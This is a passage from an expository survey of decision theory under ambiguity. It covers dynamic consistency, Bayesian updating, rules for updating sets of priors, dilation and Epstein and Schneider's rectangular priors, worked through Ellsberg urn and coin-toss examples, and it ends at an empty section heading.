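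In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) replied that such arguments assume consequentialism, and that an agent that violates P2 has good reason to reject it. Under expected utility, preferences are *separable*, meaning that each state adds its own term to an act's value, regardless of the payoffs in other states. An agent with separable preferences can ignore states it has ruled out. For the urn agent, though, the payoff on yellow was part of what made red attractive. Machina compared a risk the agent has already run to something it has already consumed, which is gone but may still affect what it wants next.

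Suppose the agent would have received h outside E. On Machina's account, after learning E it should prefer f to g exactly when it preferred fEh to gEh beforehand. When the urn agent hears "not yellow" and recalls that yellow would have paid 1, it still compares 2/3 with 7/12 and stays with red. The bookmaker gets only one payment, for an exchange the agent still endorses. If yellow would have paid 0, the agent compares 1/3 with 1/4 and bets on black, as planned.

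Machina's best-known example is about a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than give it to either. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and demands another toss. Under consequentialism he has a point, since the first toss is over and his mother faces the same choice as before. But she can reasonably answer that he has had his chance.

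A defender of Hammond could say that getting a treat after a fair toss is a different consequence from getting it without one, in which case the mother's choices need not violate P2. Hammond similarly includes psychological regret in the description of a consequence. This works well for the mother, who cares about fairness, but is less convincing for the urn, where winning on red would have to be a different consequence depending on whether yellow would also have won. If every forgone payoff may enter the description of a consequence, P2 no longer rules out any pattern of choice.

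Machina's reply shows that violating P2 need not lead to broken plans or sure losses, but his agent must keep track of what it would have received on every branch it has ruled out. It cannot solve a tree by backward induction, because its last choices depend on those payoffs. It is also unclear how far back this record should go, since any decision can count as a late node in some longer tree.

In a 1990 book, the philosopher Edward McClennen described a *resolute* chooser, who picks the best plan at the start and carries it out because it resolved to, even where it would choose differently if it came to the decision fresh. Unlike Strotz's consistent planner, which predicts its later choices and works around them, the resolute chooser expects its later self to follow the plan. McClennen's critics ask why that later self should cooperate.

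### A theorem about beliefs

An agent of Machina's kind can keep its plans without satisfying P2. Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, show that if its choices reflect beliefs at all, those beliefs must still be probabilities, and it must update them by Bayes' rule. They keep Savage's axioms apart from P2 and add dynamic consistency. The axioms they keep require the following:

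- The agent has a complete and transitive ranking of acts.
- If it prefers one consequence to another, it also prefers to receive that consequence on any event it thinks possible, with everything else held the same.
- The events it would rather bet on do not depend on the prize. In the example of Etner, Jeleva and Tallon (2009), in *Decision theory under uncertainty*, someone who would rather win 100 euros on E than on F should also rather win a car on E than on F.
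- It is not indifferent among all consequences.
- It can divide the states so finely that changing an act's result on any one piece never reverses a strict preference.

The third of these axioms lets us infer an agent's beliefs from its bets. If the agent would rather have a prize depend on E than on F, it thinks E is more likely. A probability can represent this ranking only if combining E and F with the same event, one that overlaps neither, never changes which is more likely. Savage derived this property from P2, but dynamic consistency can replace P2 in that derivation.

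In the urn example, suppose that after the agent learns "not yellow", its belief about whether black is more likely than red does not depend on what yellow would have paid. If the agent is dynamically consistent and initially prefers a bet on black to a bet on red, it must also prefer a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. An agent that makes Ellsberg's choices therefore cannot both follow its plans and hold such a belief. Under Machina's rule it follows its plans, but its bets after "not yellow" do not reflect a single opinion about which colour is more likely.

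The theorem constrains beliefs but does not by itself imply expected utility. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, gives an example in which a ball is drawn from 100 numbered balls that the agent thinks are equally likely. If the number is 11 or lower, the agent chooses between a sure million and a gamble that pays five million unless the ball is number 1. If the number is higher, the agent receives a fixed amount x, which is either nothing or a million. Suppose the agent values an act by adding the square of the probability of getting at least a million to the square of the probability of getting five million.

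| | Sure million | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In advance, x = 0 | 0.11² = 0.0121 | 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02 | Gamble |
| In advance, x = 1 million | 1² = 1 | 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901 | Sure million |
| After learning "11 or lower", ignoring x | 1² = 1 | (10/11)² + (10/11)² ≈ 1.65 | Gamble |

The agent has a single prior and updates it correctly, yet it abandons its plan to take the sure million when x is a million. It violates P2 because it does not weigh probabilities as expected utility requires. Baccelli and Hartmann note that an agent can violate P2 in this way and still satisfy the second axiom on the list. By following Machina's rule, the agent can keep both plans and still have Bayesian beliefs, so getting from Bayesian beliefs to expected utility also requires consequentialism.

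### Ghirardato's equivalence

Economists already regarded the link between dynamic consistency, expected utility and Bayes' rule as folk wisdom when Ghirardato (2002) proved it explicitly in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, without assuming objective probabilities. The agent has a present ranking of acts, ≽, and another ranking, ≽ₑ, for each event E that it thinks possible and might learn. Two axioms connect these rankings. Under dynamic consistency, if f and g give the same results outside E, the agent ranks them the same way before and after learning E. Under consequentialism, in the narrow sense, if f and g give the same results inside E, the agent is indifferent between them after learning E.

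For any acts f, g and h, these axioms give

fEh ≽ gEh ⇔ fEh ≽ₑ gEh ⇔ f ≽ₑ g.

The first step uses dynamic consistency, because the two acts agree outside E. The second uses consequentialism, because inside E, fEh is the same as f and gEh is the same as g. Since h does not appear in the last comparison, replacing it with another act h′ cannot change the first comparison, as P2 requires.

Conversely, if present preferences satisfy P2, the conditional preferences that Savage defined from them satisfy both axioms. Savage only assumed that these conditional preferences would match the agent's preferences after learning E, whereas Ghirardato treats those later preferences as separate objects, and his axioms require the match.

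With the rest of Savage's axioms in place, the agent has a prior p and a utility function u. The terms outside E cancel when it compares fEh with gEh, so it prefers f to g after learning E exactly when

Σ p(s) u(f(s)) > Σ p(s) u(g(s)), summing over the states in E.

Dividing both sides by p(E) leaves the comparison unchanged and turns the weights into p(s)/p(E), the posterior given by Bayes' rule. Any other posterior can make the agent act against its plan. Suppose an expected-utility agent thinks the urn holds 40 black, 36 red and 44 yellow balls. It prefers black to red whether yellow pays 0 or 1. After it learns that the ball is not yellow, its posterior for black should be 40/76, or about 0.53. If it moved to 0.6 instead, it would pay 0.56 for a ticket that pays 1 if the ball is black. But in advance, agreeing to buy that ticket if the ball is not yellow is worth 40/120 − 0.56 × 76/120,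 or about −0.02, so the agent would have planned to refuse. Whenever the adopted posterior differs from the Bayesian one, a ticket priced between them creates such a conflict.

*Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* describes dynamic consistency as the primary justification for Bayesian updating, but notes that the conclusion holds only if updating means assigning a probability measure to each event. The theorem doesn't cover an agent whose updating also depends on what it had planned or what else it could have chosen. The axioms also have to hold for every event the agent might learn. An agent that expects only certain signals needs to satisfy P2 only for those, and later theories of ambiguity use this weaker requirement. Siniscalchi points out another assumption, *reduction*, under which the agent values a plan only by the act it amounts to. An agent that dislikes suspense may violate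 reduction by paying to avoid waiting for a signal, even if the wait leaves every payoff the same.

### What the theorem leaves free

The events in Ghirardato's theorem can be signals. A state then has to specify both the fact of interest and the signal, for example "demand is high and the survey is good". Noor and Yang review this version, in which the agent's prior covers every pair of a fact ω and a signal s. One can read the agent's signal model from that prior as

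π(s | ω) = p(ω, s) / p(ω).

The agent's choices determine π uniquely. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to update π by Bayes' rule, but π can differ from the process that generates the signals and from what someone has told the agent about that process.

The earlier firm is inconsistent because it believes the survey is right 80% of the time but moves its probability of high demand only to 0.65 or 0.35. Today it values a ticket that pays if demand is high and the survey is good at 0.4, but it expects to value it at 0.325 later. Another firm might think there is a 50% chance that the survey company tosses a coin instead of asking anyone. It would then believe the survey is right with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. This firm adopts the same two posteriors, but it prices the ticket at 0.325 from the start and satisfies every axiom. An observer who sees only the firms' beliefs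 about demand before and after the survey cannot tell the two firms apart.

A consistent agent can look more biased than this. Noor and Yang describe an agent that suspects its source of reporting whatever suits the source. Suppose an advertising agency runs the survey and says the survey is right 80% of the time. The firm thinks there is a 50% chance that this is true and a 50% chance that the agency will report good news whatever it finds.

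| | Announced model | Firm's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a good result if demand is high | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Probability of a good result if demand is low | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Overall probability of a good result | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Posterior for high demand after a good result | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Posterior for high demand after a bad result | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Suppose the agency is honest. The firm then accepts bad news in full and discounts good news, so over many surveys its posteriors average 0.4, although its prior is 0.5. An observer who trusts the announced model would call the firm pessimistic, but the firm itself expects its posteriors to average 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. It prices the ticket on high demand and a good survey at 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and it expects the ticket to be worth the same amount later, 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. It never abandons a plan, and a bookmaker with no better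 information about the agency cannot guarantee a profit from it.

An observer can detect this distrust by varying the announced model. Suppose the agency now says that most surveys are inconclusive, and that a good result has probability 0.08 if demand is high and 0.02 if demand is low. The ratio is still four to one, so a firm that trusts the agency completely moves to 0.8 after a good result, as before. The suspicious firm thinks a good result is now much more likely to reflect dishonesty, so it moves only to about 0.51. Noor and Yang show that an agent that responds to rarity in this way, but satisfies their other conditions for Bayesian updating, behaves like a Bayesian that gives some weight to the announced model and the rest to its own alternative.

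Some updating rules do not fit any signal model. If the firm gave high demand a probability of 0.5 before the survey, 0.8 after a good result and 0.6 after a bad one, no beliefs about the survey could make the firm consistent, because no weighted average of 0.8 and 0.6 equals 0.5.

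## The 1990s: rules for updating a set of priors

An agent with a set of priors, unlike an agent with just one, must decide which priors to keep when evidence arrives as well as how to revise them. By the early 1990s theorists had two main answers. Under *full Bayesian updating*, the agent applies Bayes' rule to every prior in the set. Under *maximum-likelihood updating*, it keeps only the priors that gave the observed event the highest probability, then applies Bayes' rule to those. Both rules satisfy consequentialism, so neither can preserve both of the urn agent's plans. The two rules lead the agent to abandon different plans and make different forecasts.

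### The urn under each rule

The urn agent knows that 40 of the 120 balls are black and thinks that between 30 and 50 are red. It plans to bet on black if yellow pays 0 and on red if yellow pays 1. If red has prior probability a, then after "not yellow" the posterior for black is

(1/3) / (1/3 + a).

The probability of black after full Bayesian updating ranges from 4/9 to 4/7. The agent values each bet at its lowest probability of winning, as in its trades with the bookmaker, so it values black at 4/9 and red at 3/7. It therefore bets on black, which breaks its plan to bet on red in the problem where yellow pays 1.

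Under maximum likelihood, the agent keeps only the prior that made "not yellow" most likely. That event has probability 1/3 + a, which is highest when a is 5/12. The agent then reasons as though the urn certainly held 50 red balls and 30 yellow ones. It gives black exactly 4/9 and red 5/9, so it bets on red and breaks its plan for the problem where yellow pays 0.

Under each rule, the agent still carries out some of its plans. Pires axiomatized full Bayesian updating in 2002 with a condition about sure amounts. After learning E, the agent is indifferent between an act f and a sure amount x exactly when, beforehand, it was indifferent between x and a plan that gives f if E occurs and x if it does not. For example, the agent values a bet on black at 4/9 after learning "not yellow". In advance, a plan that pays 1 on black, 0 on red and 4/9 on yellow has a worst-case expected value of 1/3 + 4/9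 × 1/4, which is also 4/9. The agent can depart from its plan only when yellow pays something other than the sure amount on offer.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatized maximum-likelihood updating in 1993 for a class of sets of priors that includes the urn agent's. For these sets, the rule is equivalent to ranking acts as though the agent would have received the best possible result if the event had not occurred. In the urn example, the agent ranks acts as though yellow paid 1, so it keeps its plan for the problem in which yellow does pay 1 and abandons its plan for the other.

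The rules also differ in what the agent learns about its own priors. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, imagines an investor, Kate, who asks three experts whether the economy will grow, stay constant or shrink. She then learns that unemployment has risen, which rules out growth. The experts had put the probability of no growth at 5/12, 5/6 and 11/12. Under full Bayesian updating, Kate takes the expert who said 5/12 as seriously as before. Under maximum likelihood, she listens only to the expert who said 11/12, even though 5/6 is almost as high.

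Discarding priors can also make the order of the evidence matter. In another of Kovach's examples, four states have probabilities 1/4, 1/4 − b, 1/4 + 2b and 1/4 − b, where b lies between 0 and 1/8. If a maximum-likelihood agent learns all at once that the state is one of the first two, it settles on b = 0, because that value makes the evidence most likely. It then gives each of the two states a probability of 1/2. If it first learns only that the fourth state is false, it settles on b = 1/8 and discards every other prior. When it then learns that the third state is also false, it gives the first state a probability of 2/3. To forecast its beliefs, this agent has to foresee both what the evidence will be and how it will be split up. A full Bayesian agent ends up with the same beliefs either way.

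### Dilation

Under full Bayesian updating, an agent may know in advance that its beliefs will become vaguer whatever it learns. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study of this effect, called *dilation*, in 1993. A signal dilates an event if every possible value of the signal gives the event a range of posterior probabilities that extends beyond the range of priors at both ends.

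Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, illustrate it with two tosses of a fair coin. Each toss has a probability of exactly 1/2 of landing heads, but the outcome of the second may depend on the first, and the agent has no idea how. The probability t that both land heads could be anything from 0 to 1/2. Then

P(first heads | second heads) = t / (1/2) = 2t,

P(first heads | second tails) = (1/2 − t) / (1/2) = 1 − 2t.

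The agent now gives heads on the first toss a probability of exactly 1/2. Once it sees the second toss, its range for the first will be the whole interval from 0 to 1, whichever way the second landed. Maximum likelihood updating does not narrow this range, because every prior gave the observed result a probability of 1/2, so the rule discards none of them.

A maxmin agent would pay to avoid seeing the second toss. Suppose a ticket costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the first toss landed heads. Buying it now is worth 0.1. After seeing the second toss, the agent would value the purchase at its worst case, −0.4, so it would decline and get 0. An agent that foresees this will pay up to 0.1 to decide before seeing the toss. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that this conflicts with Good's theorem that free evidence is worth having.

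The urn can also produce dilation if the agent gets its information differently. Suppose someone looks at the ball and truthfully says either "not red" or "not yellow". If the ball is black, they toss a fair coin to choose which to say, and the agent knows this. The probability of hearing "not yellow" is now 1/6 + a, and the posterior for black is (1/6) / (1/6 + a), which lies between 2/7 and 2/5. The agent's priors treat red and yellow alike, so "not red" leads to the same range.

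If the only other possible message was "yellow", the probability of black after the message "not yellow" is between 4/9 and 4/7. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) warns against taking an observed event literally in this way, because the right way to update depends on assumptions about how the information reached the agent.

Under maximum likelihood updating, an agent who learns "not yellow" keeps only the prior with 50 red balls, and one who learns "not red" keeps only the prior with 50 yellow balls. In both cases the posterior probability of black is 2/7.

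| | Before | After either message, full Bayesian | After either message, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of black | 1/3 | 2/7 to 2/5 | 2/7 |
| Value of a bet on black | 1/3 | 2/7 | 2/7 |
| Value of a bet against black | 2/3 | 3/5 | 5/7 |

The maximum-likelihood agent gives black a probability of 1/3 and is certain that it will soon give it 2/7, so its forecast disagrees with its prior in the same way as the hopeful firm's. No single prior produces both posteriors, because the one after "not yellow" comes from the prior with 50 red balls and the one after "not red" comes from the prior with 30. Under full Bayesian updating, the posteriors from each prior still average to 1/3. With 30 red balls, for instance, "not yellow" has probability 5/12 and leads to 2/5, while "not red" has probability 7/12 and leads to 2/7.

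Even so, a bookmaker can make money from both agents, because each will buy a ticket on black for 0.33 today and sell it back for 0.29 after either message. The full Bayesian agent still considers probabilities of black as high as 2/5, but it values the ticket using the lowest probability in its range.

### Precise now, vague later

The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that an agent cannot coherently hold a precise belief about something while being certain that it will soon be vague about it. He used a puzzle that Topey restates in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*. Mark has no idea whether some claim p is true, but he knows that Jack does. Jack takes a fair coin, paints over both faces, and writes "p" on one side and "not p" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He tosses the coin, and it lands with "p" facing up.

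Mark now knows that p is true if and only if the coin landed heads, so he must have the same attitude to both. Before the toss, his probability for heads was exactly 1/2 and his range for p was the whole interval from 0 to 1. If he now gives p a probability of 1/2, he would have done the same if the coin had landed with "not p" facing up, so he could have given p that probability before the toss. Under full Bayesian updating, he instead becomes completely vague about heads. But this too would have happened either way, so by reflection he should already be vague about the toss of a coin he knows to be fair, which White found absurd. The familiar exceptions to reflection don't apply, because Mark expects neither to forget anything nor to misread his evidence.

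James Joyce replied that Mark's two possible states of vagueness are different, as the pair of coin tosses shows. A prior with t = 0.4 gives heads on the first toss a probability of 0.8 if the second lands heads and 0.2 if it lands tails. A prior with t = 0.1 gives 0.2 if the second lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails. The range is the same after either result, but these two priors swap positions within it.

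Topey answers that such differences do not matter when beliefs are precise. In Topey's example, Mark thinks there is a 0.3 probability that Amanda was at his party. Tomorrow he will learn one of two facts about the guests, and either would raise that probability to 0.5. He should move to 0.5 now, even though the two facts would leave him with different beliefs about the other guests. Topey also argues that if Mark's attitudes to heads differ between the two outcomes, his initial attitudes to p and to "not p" must differ as well, though he has no evidence for either.

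The party example is weaker than it looks because it involves a single prior. Two posteriors of 0.5 can only average to 0.5, so 0.3 was wrong. In the coin case, every prior in the set has posteriors that average to 1/2, and only one has the same posterior, 1/2, after both results. A defender of Joyce can also accept that Mark's attitudes to p and "not p" differ, since any prior that gives p a probability of 0.8 gives "not p" 0.2. The forecast is therefore coherent as a description of belief. It causes a problem when the agent has to act, because maxmin uses only the bottom of the range, which is the same after either result.

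Pedersen and Wheeler defend dilation by examining when it can happen. If every prior in the set treats the signal and the event as independent, the signal cannot dilate the event. For closed, convex sets of priors, they give an exact condition for dilation. For each signal, all the priors whose posteriors are close enough to the bottom of the range must treat the event and the signal as negatively correlated, and all those close enough to the top must treat them as positively correlated. In the urn, if there are exactly 40 red balls, the message doesn't change the probability of black, so an agent that knew there were 40 would keep its 1/3. Hearing "not yellow" makes black more likely if there are fewer than 40 red balls and less likely if there are more.

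In White's puzzle, a prior that gives p the probability b also gives heads the probability b once the "p" side lands up, so only the prior with b = 1/2 treats the two as independent. Yet much of the puzzle's force comes from the thought that Mark can learn nothing from the painted side about whether the coin landed heads. Pedersen and Wheeler add that, for a set of priors, a signal can be *irrelevant* to an event, meaning that it doesn't change the ends of the event's probability range, without being independent of the event under every prior. Irrelevance may also hold in only one direction. An agent that knows a signal is irrelevant should choose a set of priors that reflects this, and it will then avoid dilation. On their view, White and Joyce disagree about which model fits the story, and this disagreement doesn't bear on whether imprecise probabilities are coherent. Their remedy doesn't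 help the agent with the two tosses, because that agent knows nothing about how the tosses are related.

That agent could ignore the second toss. *Safe Probability* (2016) works out when this is safe. In its example, a decision maker knows that an event has probability 0.9 but not how it depends on a signal. If she ignores the signal and keeps 0.9, her expectations will be right on average for any bet whose payoff depends only on the event. They may be wrong if the signal affects which bets she is offered. The agent with the two tosses can safely buy the ticket for 0.4 and gain 0.1 on average. But suppose the tosses always land opposite ways, and a bookmaker offers the ticket only when the second lands heads. The agent would then lose 0.4 every time it bought one.

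### Rules between the extremes

*Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) cites dilation as one motive for studying rules under which evidence narrows the range instead. If the number of possible signals is finite, full Bayesian updating cannot move both ends of the range inward after every signal. The posteriors of the lowest prior average to that prior's value, so at least one of them must be as low or lower.

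Kovach proposes a compromise, *partial Bayesian updating*. After an event E, the agent keeps a prior π only if

π(E) ≥ ρ × (the highest probability that any prior in the set gave E),

and then applies Bayes' rule to the priors it has kept. The threshold ρ lies between 0 and 1 and may vary with the event. At 0 the agent is a full Bayesian, and at 1 it uses maximum likelihood. Kate could use a threshold of 0.8 to drop the expert who said 5/12 and keep the other two.

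In the original urn problem, where the agent learns whether the ball is yellow, a threshold of up to 7/9 keeps every prior. At a threshold of 0.8, the agent keeps only the priors with at least 32 red balls and values bets on black and red equally, at 4/9. It bets on black if the threshold is lower and on red if it is higher, regardless of what yellow would have paid. Changing the threshold therefore changes which plan the agent breaks, and the agent is willing to carry out whichever plan it made only when the threshold is exactly 0.8.

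Kovach's axioms keep half of Pires's condition. If the agent is willing in advance to give up a sure amount for an act should E occur, it must still be willing after learning E. But after learning E, it may also want an exchange that it would have refused to commit to in advance. Suppose the maximum-likelihood agent holds a sure 0.5 and considers a plan to swap it for a bet on red if the ball is not yellow. In advance, the plan's worst-case value is 1/4 + 0.5 × 5/12, or about 0.46, so the agent declines. After learning "not yellow", it values the bet at 5/9 and wants the swap.

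Another axiom requires that if the agent keeps a prior, it also keeps every prior that made the event more likely. Kovach's rule satisfies this axiom, but Cheng's (2021) rule, in which the agent shrinks the whole set towards the maximum-likelihood priors before updating, does not. In one of Kovach's examples, Cheng's rule drops a prior that gave the event probability 0.8 and keeps one that gave it 0.65. Hill (2022) offers an even more general account, in which the agent's confidence in its beliefs determines which priors it updates. Full Bayesian and maximum-likelihood updating are special cases of this account.

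An agent can also revise in this way without being averse to ambiguity. In Suleymanov's (2025) *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, the agent acts on a single *benchmark* prior, its best guess, but also has a set of priors it cannot rule out. When an event occurs, the agent chooses the prior in the set under which the event was most likely and updates it by Bayes' rule. If several priors tie, it chooses the one whose posterior is closest to the benchmark's.

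In the 120-ball urn, a natural benchmark gives each colour probability 1/3, so the agent is at first indifferent between betting on black and on red. After hearing "not yellow", it moves to the prior with 50 red balls, gives red probability 5/9, and strictly prefers to bet on red. If it instead hears "not black", which has probability 2/3 under every prior, it keeps the benchmark and gives red and yellow probability 1/2 each.

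This agent acts on one prior, so its forecast can be tested by comparing its average posterior with that prior. Its benchmark gives "not yellow" a probability of 2/3. If the agent correctly predicts how it will update, its average posterior is 2/3 × 4/9 ≈ 0.30 for black and 2/3 × 5/9 ≈ 0.37 for red, though its prior for each is 0.33. No single probability for the message would make both averages match the prior, because black would need 3/4 and red would need 3/5. If the agent instead expects to apply Bayes' rule to its benchmark, the averages match, but it has mispredicted how it will update.

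Evidence can also widen a set of beliefs because the agent doubts the evidence. *Conservative Updating* (Kovach, 2021) describes an agent that adopts a mixture of its prior and the Bayesian posterior. The firm that moved from 0.5 to 0.65 after a good survey, rather than to the Bayesian 0.8, gave the two equal weight. When Kovach extends the model to sets of priors, an agent that began with one prior may end up with many. For example, the firm could have a range from 0.65 to 0.8 after the survey and begin to avoid ambiguous bets.

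All these rules start from the old set of priors. In practice, organizations often discard the old set and build a new one around their latest estimate. Yanç calls the set that full Bayesian updating would have produced *inherited*, and the new one *fresh*. In the earlier example, the agent planned to take a safe 0.3 under the inherited range of about 0.63 to 0.90, but switched to the risky option under the fresh range of 0.7 to 0.9. Judged by the inherited range, the agent loses about 0.04 by switching. Yanç calls this kind of loss the *Price of Relearning*.

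The two ranges differ because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the high state by the same factor, here four, under every prior. The odds at the top of the original range, 0.3 to 0.7, are about 5.4 times those at the bottom, and the inherited range keeps that ratio. In the fresh range, the ratio is only about 3.9. Yanç proves that rebuilding matches inheritance for every possible signal only if the range, measured in log odds, keeps the same shape around the central estimate however much evidence comes in. But statisticians usually want a range to shrink towards the truth as data accumulate. If the evidence is varied enough and can be arbitrarily weak, a rebuilding rule that always matches inheritance can shrink in this way only if the range started as a single point.

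## 2003: sets of priors built around expected information

The updating rules of the 1990s take a set of priors as given, and an agent following them will sometimes abandon its plans. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, instead required the agent to keep its plans and asked which sets of priors make this possible. They found that the set has to fit the information the agent expects to receive.

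Sarin and Wakker had already found part of this in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility* (1998). They considered agents that use one family of decision rules at every stage of a problem. Such an agent can satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism if it has a set of priors, whereas two rival families allow departures from expected utility in at most one stage. Epstein and Schneider credit them with observing, in a special setting, that a *rectangular* set of priors is sufficient for dynamic consistency, and their own theorem shows that rectangularity is also necessary.

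### A fixed schedule

In Epstein and Schneider's model, a schedule sets out in advance what the agent might learn and when. At each date the agent finds out which of several events has occurred, and later dates divide those events more finely. The agent cannot add a signal to the schedule or remove one. Their axioms require the following:

- At each point on the schedule, the agent's preferences depend only on what it has learned and on what can still happen.
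- At each point, its preferences satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for maxmin expected utility.
- Its ranking of lotteries with known odds is the same at every date and in every state.
- If two plans give the same results up to now, and the agent will find the first at least as good next period whatever it learns, it finds the first at least as good now.
- It thinks every event on the schedule is possible.

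The first axiom is consequentialism and the fourth is dynamic consistency. Ghirardato's theorem imposes similar conditions for every event the agent might learn, and Epstein and Le Breton found that such conditions rule out ambiguity in the agent's beliefs. Here the conditions apply only to events on the schedule, so they allow some ambiguity.

An agent satisfies the axioms if and only if it ranks plans by their lowest expected discounted utility over a rectangular set of priors, and updates every prior in the set by Bayes' rule. A set is rectangular if it contains every combination of its own beliefs about the next signal with its own posteriors after each signal. Suppose the next signal will reveal which of the events E₁, …, Eₙ has occurred. Take any priors m, p₁, …, pₙ from the set, with repeats allowed. The set must then also contain the prior q that gives each state s in Eᵢ the probability

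q(s) = m(Eᵢ) × pᵢ(s | Eᵢ).

The same must hold at every later point on the schedule. A set with one prior always meets this condition, because recombining a prior with itself gives the same prior. Full Bayesian updating, one of several proposals in the 1990s, now follows from the axioms.

### Why the recursion works

With a rectangular set, the agent can choose the worst belief about the next signal and the worst posterior after each signal separately. For an act f that pays off at the end, its lowest expected utility is therefore

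V(f) = min over m of Σᵢ m(Eᵢ) × [min over p of the expected utility of f given Eᵢ].

The terms in square brackets are the values the agent will place on f after each signal. If f will be worth at least as much as g after every signal, each bracketed term for f is at least as large as the one for g, and so is the weighted sum for any m. The agent therefore finds f at least as good as g in advance, as dynamic consistency requires. It can also solve a decision tree by backward induction without later departing from its plan.

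When the set is not rectangular, the prior that is worst for an act after one signal may be far from the worst after another. The agent's value for the act today can then exceed the value it gets by working backward, because no single prior in the set gives an expected utility as low as the formula does. The proof that the set must be rectangular uses this gap. A dynamically consistent agent's value for every act must match the formula. The lowest expected utilities of all acts uniquely determine a closed, convex set of priors, so the agent's set must be the one that contains all the combinations.

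### The urn's rectangular set

For the urn agent that expects to hear whether the ball is yellow, the probability of "not yellow" ranges from 7/12 to 3/4, and the probability of black after that announcement ranges from 4/9 to 4/7. In the original set, one rises as the other falls, so their product, the overall probability of black, is always 1/3.

Any set of priors has a smallest rectangular set that contains it, its *rectangular hull*. The hull for the urn lets the probability of the announcement and the posterior probability of black vary independently. The probability of black is their product, so it ranges from 7/12 × 4/9 = 7/27 to 3/4 × 4/7 = 3/7. The upper end combines the announcement's probability under the prior with 50 red balls and the posterior from the prior with 30. This range corresponds to about 31 to 51 black balls, although the agent knows there are 40. The ranges for red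 and yellow remain 1/4 to 5/12.

| Bet | Value with the original set | Value with the rectangular hull |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 | 7/27 ≈ 0.259 |
| Red | 1/4 = 0.250 | 1/4 = 0.250 |
| Red or yellow | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | 4/7 ≈ 0.571 |
| Black or yellow | 7/12 ≈ 0.583 | 7/12 ≈ 0.583 |

The agent still prefers black to red, but it now prefers black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow, so it no longer makes the second Ellsberg choice. This is because it will prefer black after learning "not yellow", and it must now have the same preference in advance. The bookmaker can no longer profit from the two swaps, because the agent refuses the first one.

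The agent's prior for black has changed before any draw or announcement, because of what the agent expects to hear. A different schedule of announcements would have changed it differently. If the agent expects to hear only whether the ball is black, its original set is already rectangular. Every prior gives black 1/3, and red's share of the other 80 balls runs from 3/8 to 5/8, so recombining these beliefs adds no new priors. If the agent expects to hear either "not red" or "not yellow", as in the example of dilation, both messages lead to the same range for black, and the hull gives black that range from the start.

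| What the agent expects to hear before the bet settles | Probability of black now | Value of a bet on black |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the ball is black | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| "Not red" or "not yellow", by coin toss if black | 2/7 to 2/5 | 2/7 |
| Whether the ball is yellow | 7/27 to 3/7 | 7/27 |

Epstein and Schneider state that rectangularity depends on the schedule, so a set that is rectangular for one schedule may not be rectangular for another. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, later tied the restriction to the information the agent itself has in mind.

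### Known odds

Losing the 1/3 can change which bets the agent accepts. If a ticket on black costs 0.30, the agent would buy it when no announcement about yellow is due but refuse it when one is. It refuses even though the ticket pays on the colour of the ball either way and the agent will have no further decision to make about it.

The two coin tosses that produced dilation are a more extreme case. The rectangular hull gives heads on the first toss every probability from 0 to 1 before the agent has seen anything. The agent must therefore already be completely vague about a coin it knows to be fair, which White found absurd. It will no longer pay 0.1 to buy its 0.4 ticket before seeing the second toss, but only because it no longer wants the ticket.

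With enough ambiguity, the hull can even reverse a choice between two bets with known odds. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* gives an example, and the same reversal occurs with the 120-ball urn if the agent allows for anywhere from 1 to 79 red balls. The known chance of winning is 1/3 for a bet on black and 2/3 for a bet against it. But once the agent expects to hear about yellow, the hull gives black a range from about 0.11 to 0.97. The agent then values the bet on black at 0.11 and the bet against it at 0.03, so it chooses the bet on black, even though that bet is half as likely to win.

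Epstein and Schneider do not defend their model for the urn. They find the second Ellsberg choice intuitive even when the announcement is coming, and conclude that ambiguity can make dynamic consistency questionable in some settings. They think the problem arises when people have firm views about bets that depend on more than the next signal. A bet on red or yellow is one example, because the announcement about yellow does not always settle it. Beliefs formed one step at a time cannot represent the fact that red and yellow together make up 80 balls.

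They reply that people in much of economics and finance do think one step at a time. Their example is a quantity that goes up or down by 1 each period, where the agent knows only that the chance of a rise lies in some interval. If the interval is 0.4 to 0.6 after every history, these one-step beliefs generate a unique rectangular set, and there are no known odds for it to contradict. But the set allows the chance of a rise in the second period to depend on what happened in the first, so it gives exactly one rise in two periods a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. For an agent convinced that one unknown chance governs both periods, the range would be only 0.48 to 0.5.

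Epstein and Schneider's second defence is that the priors representing an agent's preferences can differ from the probability laws it thinks possible, because preferences also reflect the agent's reasoning, including backward induction. An agent may think that the true law lies within a certain statistical distance of a reference model. The laws within that distance do not form a rectangular set, but the agent can still evaluate its plans with the set's rectangular hull. Epstein and Schneider know of no intuitive choice that using the hull would rule out, though they admit they cannot prove there is none.

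In the urn example, the distinction would let the agent keep believing that exactly 40 balls are black while valuing a bet on black at 7/27. But the agent would still turn down the ticket at 0.30, and an observer could no longer infer its beliefs about black from its bets. The alternatives that keep both Ellsberg choices require the agent either to update in a way that depends on its plan or to foresee that it will change its mind.

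### Who may join the panel

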